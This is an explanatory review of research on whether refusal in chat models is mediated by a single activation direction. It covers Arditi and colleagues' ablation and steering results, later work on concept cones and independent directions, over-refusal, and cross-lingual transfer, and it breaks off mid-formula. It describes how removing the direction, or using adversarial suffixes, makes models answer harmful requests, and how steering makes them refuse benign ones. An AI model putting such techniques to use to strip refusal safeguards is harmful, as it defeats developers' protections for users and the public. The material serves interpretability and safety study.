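# Is Refusal in Language Models a Single Direction? Critiques and Extensions of Andy Arditi's Finding

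## What Arditi and co-authors claimed

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it, typically with an apology followed by a reason. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In that later stage they also teach it to refuse requests for help with, for instance, fraud or weapons. It is hard to find out how the network produces these refusals, because its workings consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of those numbers.

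In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models. In each, they found one direction in the model's internal activations that affected whether the model refused requests. When they removed it, the model answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Andy Arditi, then an independent researcher, wrote the paper with Oscar Obeso, Aaquib Syed, Daniel Paleka, Nina Rimsky (Nina Panickssery in the published version), Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda. They presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. Much later research on refusal starts from this result, and a good part of it disputes that a single direction is responsible.

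The project began as a search for a circuit, the set of network components that together produce a behaviour. In 2023 Arditi found six attention heads (components that move information between words) in Meta's Llama-2 7B that were enough to cause a refusal. But the model still refused harmful requests when those heads were switched off, and Arditi took this to suggest "other pathways that trigger refusal". The search had produced only a rough outline of a circuit.

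The team then tried a more abstract description. In the April 2024 forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues proposed that many different harmful prompts all produce the same intermediate feature, a bottleneck, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

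### Directions, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called its activation. This list usually has thousands of entries and is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to.

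Many interpretability researchers work on the assumption that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that an activation further along the direction expresses the concept more strongly. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has considerable evidence behind it but remains contested. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushes a model towards any of four different tasks, depending only on how much of it one adds. A direction that changes behaviour therefore does not necessarily represent a single concept. The finding about refusal does not strictly depend on the hypothesis, since it concerns how behaviour changes when someone removes or adds a particular vector.

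To find their vector, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They subtracted the average activations on the harmless instructions from the average on the harmful ones to get the difference-in-means direction. Because activations differ across layers and tokens, this gives many candidates for each model. They kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts. Removing it had to suppress refusal, adding it had to induce refusal, and the model's other behaviour had to change little.

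Two operations then test the chosen direction. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along it and leaves everything else in place. If *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* is an activation, ablation replaces *x* with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

where r·x, the dot product, measures how far *x* extends along *r*. Take an activation of only two numbers, x = (5, 10), and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then r·x = 3 + 8 = 11. Multiplying *r* by 11 gives (6.6, 8.8), and subtracting that from *x* leaves x′ = (−1.6, 1.2). The dot product of *r* with x′ is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, so nothing along *r* remains. In two dimensions this discards half of what the activation could express. In a model with thousands of dimensions it discards very little, which is what makes a large change in behaviour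 informative.

Subtracting a fixed amount of the refusal direction generally worked less well than ablating it, and Arditi offered a reason in the discussion under the April post. The component along this direction is already close to zero on most harmless prompts but strongly positive on harmful ones. Suppose the harmful value is 11, as in the example. Subtracting 11 everywhere brings the harmful prompt to zero but moves a harmless one to about −11, far from where the model normally operates, whereas ablation brings both to zero. Arditi tentatively suggested that refusal resembles an on-off feature, unlike sentiment, which comes in degrees and can be steered both ways.

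### What the experiments found

The 13 models came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. They ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm, including fraud, harassment and malware. They tested adding it on 100 harmless instructions.

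Both predictions held across the 13 models. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal rates on the harmful requests, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse ordinary requests, sometimes with odd justifications. Gemma 7B, asked for five books about machine learning, replied that providing such a list would be unethical.

A drop in refusals alone would have been weak evidence, because a damaged model also stops refusing. The researchers therefore checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and used a separate classifier to check it for harmful content. Arditi gave the example of a model that only repeats the word "turtle", which would count as not refusing but also as safe. The ablated models gave unsafe answers, so they were still producing relevant text. Most of them scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic,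 but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues used several measures of coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way.

Some further support came from adversarial suffixes, which can stop a model from refusing without any edits to its activations. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker puts after a harmful request. Arditi found that the refusal direction was equally strong over the words of the request with or without the suffix, as it had to be, because these models process text from left to right. But at the tokens just before the reply, the direction was much weaker with the adversarial suffix than with a random suffix of the same length. The direction was therefore weaker when refusal failed, though the paper analyzed only one model and one suffix.

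Part of this was already known. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues extracted directions for harmfulness from the chat model Vicuna 13B and used them to make it refuse more. When the April post appeared, Zou objected that it was very close to this earlier work and pointed to a demonstration that bypassed refusal by reversing the sign of the added direction. Arditi apologised for the missing citation but disputed that the results were the same, because the demonstration covered one prompt on one model. He said that inducing refusal was already established, and that the new result was an intervention that bypassed refusal consistently across models and left them coherent.

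The results varied across models. Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation into the weights, an edit mathematically equivalent to ablating while the model runs, and measured how many harmful test requests each edited model answered. Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of them without a system prompt (the standing text a developer places before the user's request) and 22.6% with its default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made hardly any difference.

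Llama-2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. A plausible explanation is that the edited Llama-2 was following a written instruction to decline, and that following instructions does not depend on the refusal direction in the way that trained refusal does. Whatever the cause, removing one direction was not enough in that setting, since the model still failed to comply with more than three quarters of the requests.

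### Four readings of "a single direction"

The paper's title can be read as claims of very different strength. The weakest is that one direction is enough to control refusal, so that removing it largely stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. The 2024 experiments tested this claim and support it well, apart from cases like Llama-2 with its system prompt. Arditi and colleagues described their paper as closer to an existence proof than to a study of how best to extract the direction. They also warned that the result might not hold for untested models, especially larger and proprietary ones. The models they used date from 2023 and early 2024, and none had been trained, as in some later defences, to keep refusing after a direction is removed.

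The experiments do not establish the stronger claim that no other direction controls refusal, though they are easily mistaken for evidence of it. If ablating *r* stops refusal, then no separate mechanism could produce refusal without *r*, at least on those prompts. But refusal may also need another direction, as a lamp needs both a bulb and a fuse. Arditi and colleagues did not look for one. Their method computes an average difference at each position and layer and then selects one, so it would end with a single direction whether or not others existed. Arditi called the selection the "most finicky part" of the method. One commenter on the April post, who experimented with Qwen models, reported that directions taken from different token positions and layers each worked near where they were taken.

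Another researcher, Andrew Mack, had found two orthogonal (perpendicular) steering vectors that both bypassed refusal. Arditi guessed that their effects further along in the network would be very similar, as they would be if different inputs fed the same bottleneck. Mack checked, and *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies* includes his result. The cosine similarity of the two effects, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, was 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the marker just before the model's reply. This favours the bottleneck explanation, but not decisively, because it covers only one pair and Mack's steering vectors had somewhat similar effects in general, with an average similarity of 0.25 across pairs. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched systematically and, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, reported several independent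 directions as well as concept cones, which are whole sets of directions that control refusal.

The test requests were all harmful and all in English, so the 2024 experiments do not show that the same direction serves every kind of refusal or every language, though the title could also be read that way. The requests did span ten categories of harm, which is evidence of some breadth. But the experiments did not examine whether models use the same direction when they decline because they lack the information or because the question makes no sense.

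The most ambitious reading is that refusal has no further internal structure, so finding the direction explains the behaviour. Arditi and co-authors came close to this reading at one point in their April post. They plotted the activations along the axes of greatest variation and found that the first axis alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, which they called strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension. The plot is weaker evidence than that, because two well-separated groups of prompts tend to differ mainly along the line that joins their averages, however complicated the process that sorted them. The plot also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas a study of refusal would ideally compare refused prompts with answered ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same for an ordinary chat model, but they can differ. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, adversarial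 suffixes stopped Vicuna from refusing, but its harmfulness directions still identified the requests as harmful with about 90% accuracy.

In both the April post and the paper, Arditi and co-authors left open what the direction represents. They named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, but the underlying concept might be harm, danger or something people have no simple name for. In the post, they added that they did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how the direction produces the words of a refusal.

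Arditi later worked on the first of those gaps with Lee and Breck. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), they divided refusal into three stages: the model computes a refusal signal from the prompt, the signal passes along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into text. They placed the 2024 result in the middle stage only. To study the first stage, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for the early features that most influenced the refusal direction in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

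One such feature concerned infectious disease. Strengthening it made the model refuse a question it normally answered, about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and the refusal cited the danger of creating a pathogen. For a question about hugging someone, the influential features concerned sexual content and domination, and strengthening them produced refusals worded differently from those that the refusal direction itself induced. The study used three prompts, written to be close to the border between refusal and compliance, and Arditi acknowledged that they were "very cherry-picked". They still show that refusal has distinct causes upstream of the direction, and that these causes affect the reason the model gives for refusing.

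## Searching for other directions that control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector, measured how removing or adding it changed the model's answers, and adjusted the vector slightly to bring those changes closer to what they wanted. They repeated this until the vector stopped improving. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, but here it changes only the vector, not the model.

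The search minimises a loss that measures how far the vector falls short of three aims. Ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave behaviour on harmless requests unchanged. These aims resemble the criteria Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their averaged vectors. For the first two aims, Wollschläger and colleagues needed example answers to imitate, which they generated with the difference-in-means direction. They ablated it to get answers to harmful requests and added it to get refusals of harmless ones.

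They tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means directions, and it lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, the test on which ablation had consistently lowered scores in 2024. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 unmodified, 47.8 with the difference-in-means direction ablated and 51.4 with the optimised one ablated. Optimisation made the drop in score 40% smaller on average, ranging from about 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The difference-in-means vector therefore seems to capture something besides refusal, which is unsurprising because it reflects every average difference between the two sets of prompts.

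Some of the damage may come from ablation itself, which moves harmless prompts to zero along the refusal direction too. Arditi had observed that most of them already lie near zero, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argued that nothing guarantees it. Suppose harmless prompts average 4 along the direction and harmful ones 15. Ablation moves both to 0, where the model may rarely operate. Marshall and colleagues remove the component and then put back the harmless average, so that both end up at 4. If *m* is the average activation on harmless prompts, their version is

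x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the last term supplies the constant. The most striking result among the ten steered models came from an RWKV model, a recurrent network that reads text by updating a running state. Plain ablation made it print nonsense, but the corrected ablation produced coherent answers. This early qualification kept a single direction but changed the neutral point from which refusal is measured.

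### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then extended their search to several vectors at once. They looked for vectors b₁, …, b_N, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another, such that every mixture of them also controls refusal. The mixtures form the set

{ λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, and not all are zero }

This set is a concept cone of dimension N. A one-dimensional cone is a single direction, and a two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂.

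The coefficients must be non-negative because a negative one would subtract a direction that promotes refusal. For example, a model's activation might consist of two numbers, with the model refusing when the first is large, whatever the second is. Adding (1, 1) or (1, −1) promotes refusal equally, and the two vectors are perpendicular, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Any combination of them with non-negative coefficients also promotes refusal, because its first number is positive. But subtracting one from the other gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which has no effect on refusal.

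To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it at random and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the worst directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, this decline was marked at five dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model). But a 1,536-dimensional space has room for far more than five perpendicular vectors, so a lack of space is probably not the whole explanation.

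It is unclear how much a five-dimensional cone proves, because the imaginary model above has a two-dimensional cone even though only one number in its activations affects refusal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this point more generally. If a direction has no effect on the later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector leaves the vector's effect unchanged, at least for small interventions. Many different vectors therefore produce the same behaviour, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them the model uses. The paper's experiments covered five traits, including formality and politeness, but not refusal.

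Ablation is a harder test than addition. In the imaginary model, ablating the direction of (1, 1) from the activation (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), which only halves the number that matters. With five perpendicular vectors, ablating the least effective one would remove at most a fifth of it. So if refusal depended on a single direction, we would expect the vectors in a high-dimensional cone to be good at inducing refusal and bad at removing it. The results partly fit this. In the Qwen models, nearly all directions still induced refusal in high-dimensional cones, while ablation worked less well. However, many of the sampled directions did remove refusal, which partial overlap with one direction does not easily explain.

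Another experiment suggests that the directions in a cone are not interchangeable. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and counted only the most effective one for each prompt. They compared this with repeatedly sampling the model's answers using one optimised direction. With few attempts, the varied directions succeeded on more prompts, which suggests that different directions fail on partly different prompts. With many attempts, chance variation in the model's answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

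Cones also exist for tasks other than refusal. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu et al., 2025) adapted the search to a task in which a model answers yes or no to whether a simple factual statement is true. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, five-dimensional cones reversed nearly all the correct answers. In Gemma 2 2B, cones reversed 100% of them with two dimensions, but 54% with three and 27% with five. Since the same kind of search finds cones for such a simple task, the cones found for refusal may reflect how these networks respond to interventions more than any special complexity in refusal.

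### Why right angles do not imply independence

The vectors that define a cone are perpendicular, so removing one component leaves the others unchanged at the layer where the ablation takes place. But later layers combine the components nonlinearly, so removing one can change the others there. Suppose an activation has perpendicular components *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and a later layer replaces *b* with *b* + max(0, *a*), where max(0, *a*) is *a* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Normally the new value of *b* is 3. If someone removes *a* beforehand, *b* is still 1 at that point, but the later layer now produces 1 instead of 3.

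Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and measured how strongly activations expressed each one on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Removing the perpendicular direction could therefore have stopped refusal simply by weakening the difference-in-means direction.

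They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions *r* and *s* meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's expression in the activations unchanged at every layer. Write xₗ for the activation at layer *l* in a normal run, and xₗ⁻ˢ for the activation at that layer in a run with *s* ablated. For every layer, the definition requires

cos(xₗ, r) = cos(xₗ⁻ˢ, r) and cos(xₗ, s) = cos(xₗ⁻ʳ, s)

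where cos is the cosine similarity. Because the comparison covers every layer, it also catches effects that appear only after later layers have combined the components. In practice, the researchers added a penalty to the loss for any change in these similarities, and they left out the last tenth of the layers because the constraint was too severe there. The directions they found are therefore only approximately independent.

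The researchers found several other directions that control refusal. Each had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all the directions found before it. Each suppressed refusal less than the last, though still more than a random vector did. The researchers could not tell whether this decline meant that a model has only a few such directions or that each added constraint makes the search harder. Results also varied a good deal between runs, so for each direction they trained five candidates and kept the best.

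They also checked whether input text could affect these directions, since an optimised vector might rely on activations that no text produces. They trained adversarial suffixes to weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes did weaken it, and they got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. But the researchers had also trained the suffixes to elicit a compliant answer, so some of that success may not have come from weakening the direction.

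Removing the directions together provides the best evidence that they differ in function. Gemma 2 2B answered more harmful requests with each further direction removed, though there was little further increase beyond four. Removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such increase, so the number of directions alone does not explain the result.

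### From several directions to several mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but their experiments better support the weaker conclusion that there are several ways to reproduce the effects of the difference-in-means direction. The researchers optimised all the vectors towards the same target answers, which came from a model with that direction ablated or amplified. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept them from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

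Representational independence does not show that two directions control refusal through separate mechanisms either, because ablating one can leave the other unchanged even when both feed the same later component. Suppose a component late in the network adds up the activation's strengths along two directions, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 1.5. If both strengths are 1, the total is 2 and the model refuses. Ablating either direction leaves the other's strength at 1, so the total falls to 1 and the model answers.

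The additive effect of removing the directions together is evidence against their being duplicates of one signal. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that removing several directions suppressed refusal more than removing one. But the imaginary component would produce this pattern too. If a more blatantly harmful request gives strengths of 2 and 2, removing one direction leaves 2, which is still above the threshold, so the model refuses unless both are removed. Joint removal is therefore good evidence that refusal has several inputs, but much weaker evidence that it has several mechanisms.

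Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) give more direct evidence for a shared mechanism in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They obtained three refusal vectors, one by averaging, one by training on example responses, and one by training on pairs of refusing and complying responses. The vectors were not very alike, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. For each vector, they traced which connections inside the model carried its effect. In Gemma 2 2B, about a tenth of the connections accounted for 85% of the effect.

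The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, both in that model and in Llama 3.2 3B. The circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas a random circuit of twice the size carried less than 10%. Vectors that look quite different can therefore work through nearly the same circuit. But Cheng and colleagues added all three vectors at the same layer, and the vectors themselves overlapped somewhat. The study did not test representationally independent directions, which might use different connections.

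In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and compared its activations before and after training. They split the change into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each explained. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it left the model unable to refuse.

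Several smaller directions responded more to a prompt's style than to its harmfulness. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and tended to weaken the dominant direction. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and strengthened the dominant direction. Removing a third made the model stop refusing jailbreaks that tell it to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement, but it still refused the other types of jailbreak.

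This looks more like one main pathway with several inputs than a set of parallel mechanisms. The smaller directions would fail the test of representational independence, because suppressing most of them shifted the activations along the dominant direction. But the model refused less even though this shift moved harmful prompts further from harmless ones along that direction, so refusal cannot depend simply on how far an activation extends along it. The smaller directions may also be partly a product of the training data, which mixed a few known styles of jailbreak with harmless prompts.

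*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions are worth using at once by adding or ablating one, two, three or five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction achieved nearly all the effect, but directions extracted by different methods often worked about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that distinct refusal directions have much the same effect when added.

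Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the gains from joint removal in Gemma 2 2B. The directions removed there were each weaker than the difference-in-means direction, so removing one left more refusal for a second or third to reduce. Wang and colleagues also took their extra directions from the remaining differences between harmful and harmless prompts, without optimising them to control refusal. In the Qwen model, ablating three or more of these directions began to make the text incoherent, which lowered the measured success of the larger sets.

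## Comparing the direction across kinds of refusal and languages

The 2024 experiments did not establish whether the same direction mediates every kind of refusal in every language. Researchers who searched for further directions also worked mostly with harmful requests in English. If there is one shared direction, an estimate of it from one kind of request or one language should also work for the others.

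### Steering with directions from different kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues estimated eleven difference-in-means directions, each from 32 requests of one kind that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. Seven kinds were requests that a model might decline because of their content, such as help with crime, hate speech or unqualified professional advice. The other four were requests that a model cannot properly answer because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks or treat it as a person.

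In Gemma 2 9B, they report a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between two of these directions, but the crime and hate speech directions had a similarity of 0.92, and the directions from general harmful requests and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Directions estimated from different prompts of the same kind had similarities of 0.95 or more, so chance differences between prompts do not explain the lower similarities between kinds.

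Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also more benign ones (over-refusal). Joad and colleagues therefore compared the directions to a single control knob. At the strengths they reported, however, Gemma refused nearly every request, harmful or benign, so its refusal rates would be the same whichever direction had caused this.

The directions are easier to tell apart at three tenths of that strength. All of them made Gemma refuse at least 91% of the harmful requests, but over-refusal was 38% to 40% with the four directions from unanswerable requests and 56% to 82% with the other seven. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. It is less clear how much weak steering raises over-refusal, because the researchers chose benign prompts so that the unsteered model had refused half of them, yet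 unsteered Llama 3 8B refused only 26% in the steering experiment.

The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering with the direction from general harmful requests made it reply that stealing is illegal and immoral. Steering with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it reply that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. On 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals under the second direction cited the model's own limits. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 7B, where safety remained the most common reason.

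Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this change of wording in Gemma 2 9B. They added the direction from harmful requests while the model responded to questions about its hidden instructions, which it already declines. Safety vocabulary such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. They also ran the reverse test, adding the direction from questions about the model while it responded to harmful requests, and found a much smaller effect. Each test used only ten prompts.

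### Removing the directions

Ablation results differed from steering results. Joad and colleagues removed each single-category direction separately and measured the share of refusals this undid on a test set drawn from all eleven kinds of request. In Gemma, removing any one direction undid at most 15% of refusals. In Llama 3, the share ranged from 14% to 40%. In Qwen 7B, it was below 13% for eight of the directions and about half or more for the other three.

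The researchers also reported a direction that undid 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma. They describe it as estimated from a mixture of all eleven sets, but their detailed results show that the three figures come from different methods. The Qwen direction came only from WildGuardMix, a general collection of harmful and benign requests. The Llama and Gemma figures are for the best of five directions estimated from short questions that the model had refused plainly. Directions estimated from an even mixture of the eleven sets undid an average of 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma.

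Even with the labels corrected, removing certain single directions undoes most refusals across the eleven sets, which suggests that these refusals share a component. If each kind of refusal had a separate mechanism, removing one direction would leave most of those mechanisms working. The refusals that survive are evidence of further components. In Gemma, removing the WildGuardMix direction undid 96% of the refusals based on content but only 25% of the refusals of unanswerable requests. The gap was much smaller in Qwen (92% versus 76%) and Llama 3 (65% versus 53%), so the case for a separate component is strong only in Gemma.

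The poor results of the single-category directions are weaker evidence for separate components than they seem. In Gemma, the directions from professional advice and from incomplete requests undid no refusals, even though the test set included requests of both kinds. Because these directions failed even on their own categories, they provide little evidence about the boundaries between categories.

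The choice of prompts may matter more. Joad and colleagues estimated two directions from WildGuardMix, selecting the prompts in different ways. Removing the first direction undid 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while removing the second undid 75.8%. This probably also explains why their results seem to contradict their claim that removing the safety direction suppresses safety refusals. The claim is untrue of the first direction but fits the second.

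Khindkar and Povarova provide somewhat better evidence for separate components, because their removals did reduce refusals in the intended category. They used a sparse autoencoder to remove 250 features associated with one kind of request. Removing the features for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the features for questions about the model cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, and the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. But in the second case, the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers and disclosed little more than before. The samples were again small, with 10 to 20 prompts per category.

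Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared by the eleven kinds of refusal. For each kind, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each one was active on refused requests than on answered benign ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, any two kinds shared at least 73% of their top 1,000 features, whereas two random lists would share about 6%. They also report that between 878 and 893 features per layer appeared in all eleven top-1,000 lists. These counts cannot be right, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800 features.

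The overlap may exaggerate how much the refusals have in common. Ten of the eleven sets used the same pool of benign requests for comparison, so a feature that is rare on those requests could appear in many lists even if it doesn't contribute to refusal. Some of the shared features were also hard to describe consistently. For example, one responded to requests about missing attachments in one set and to requests for malware in another. Other features were specific to one kind of request, such as harassment or audio transcription.

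### Harmfulness and over-refusal

The difference-in-means method compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could pick up the model's representation of harm as well as refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They took a harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens that follow it. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. They also found that a model may represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

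*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. At every layer, the model's refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that registers harm.

If a model can refuse requests it judges harmless, over-refusal may have partly different internal causes from refusal of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B using harmless tasks on alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Joad and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.1 between a comparable pair of directions in Gemma 2 9B.

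Maskey and colleagues also found that activations on over-refused requests spread over more dimensions than activations on refused harmful ones, and that the over-refusal direction varied with the task. But the number of dimensions measures how varied the activations are, not how many directions control refusal. Ablating the direction for harmful requests still cut over-refusal from 55% to 25% and refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, so the two kinds of refusal overlap considerably. Steering adapted to each task eliminated over-refusal but also reduced refusal of harmful requests to 30%. The main sample contained only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

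### One direction in many languages

The evidence for a shared direction is stronger across languages than across kinds of refusal. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated the prompts Arditi and colleagues used into 13 languages. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared steering with one, two, three and five directions.) The translations and the English originals form the PolyRefuse dataset, which has 572 harmful test prompts in each of 14 languages.

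Even without any intervention, models refused harmful requests much less often in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answered, was 1.9% in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Yoruba also had the highest rate in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

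Ablating the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language. The researchers then ablated directions estimated from German, Chinese and Thai in three models. Each ablation raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages, including those with a different script. Adding a direction lowered compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

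Wang and colleagues say the transfer occurs because the refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages. They attribute the weaker protection of some languages to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The two findings are compatible because the direction from one group of activations to another doesn't depend on the distance between them.

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction is greater than 5. In English, this component is between 0 and 2 for harmless prompts and between 8 and 12 for harmful ones, so the model refuses every harmful prompt. In another language, it is between 0 and 3 for harmless prompts and between 3 and 7 for harmful ones, so the model answers the harmful prompts below 5. The difference between the average harmful and harmless activations points the same way in both languages, but its size is 9 in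 English and 3.5 in the other language. Ablation sets the component to 0 for all these prompts, so it stops refusal in both languages.

The activations partly fit this picture. In Wang and colleagues' plots, harmful prompts that the models answered lay between harmless prompts and refused harmful ones. When the researchers shifted the activations for the answered prompts towards those for the refused ones, the models refused at least three quarters of the previously answered prompts in each of six languages.

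Their numerical measure of separation, the silhouette score, is less convincing. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the other group. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. But Yoruba scored higher than German, 0.32 compared with 0.22, even though the model's compliance rate was 82.9% in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The score depends on distances in every dimension, whereas in the example above only the position along the refusal direction matters.

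*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) examined that position more directly in three models and 18 languages. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could usually identify harmful requests from the activations, even where the models often answered them. The models represented the harm, but their activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, with much less training data, the classifier did little better than chance in the late layers. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal would therefore help in Turkish, but in Yoruba the model would first need to represent the harm reliably.

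Ifebi and colleagues also fitted concept cones and found that only the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages. They concluded that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages. However, they fitted the cones to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts and did not ablate the remaining directions, which might still affect refusal in some languages.

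### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse that clearly lacked resources for training and testing language models, and the direction estimated from it transferred poorly. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the main experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows the compliance rate (%) in each language after ablating a direction estimated from each of four source languages.

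| Source of the ablated direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The raw rates are misleading for Bashkir and Tajik, because the model answered most harmful requests in those languages before any ablation. Ivanova therefore divided the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible. If *c* is the compliance rate as a fraction, the normalised effect is

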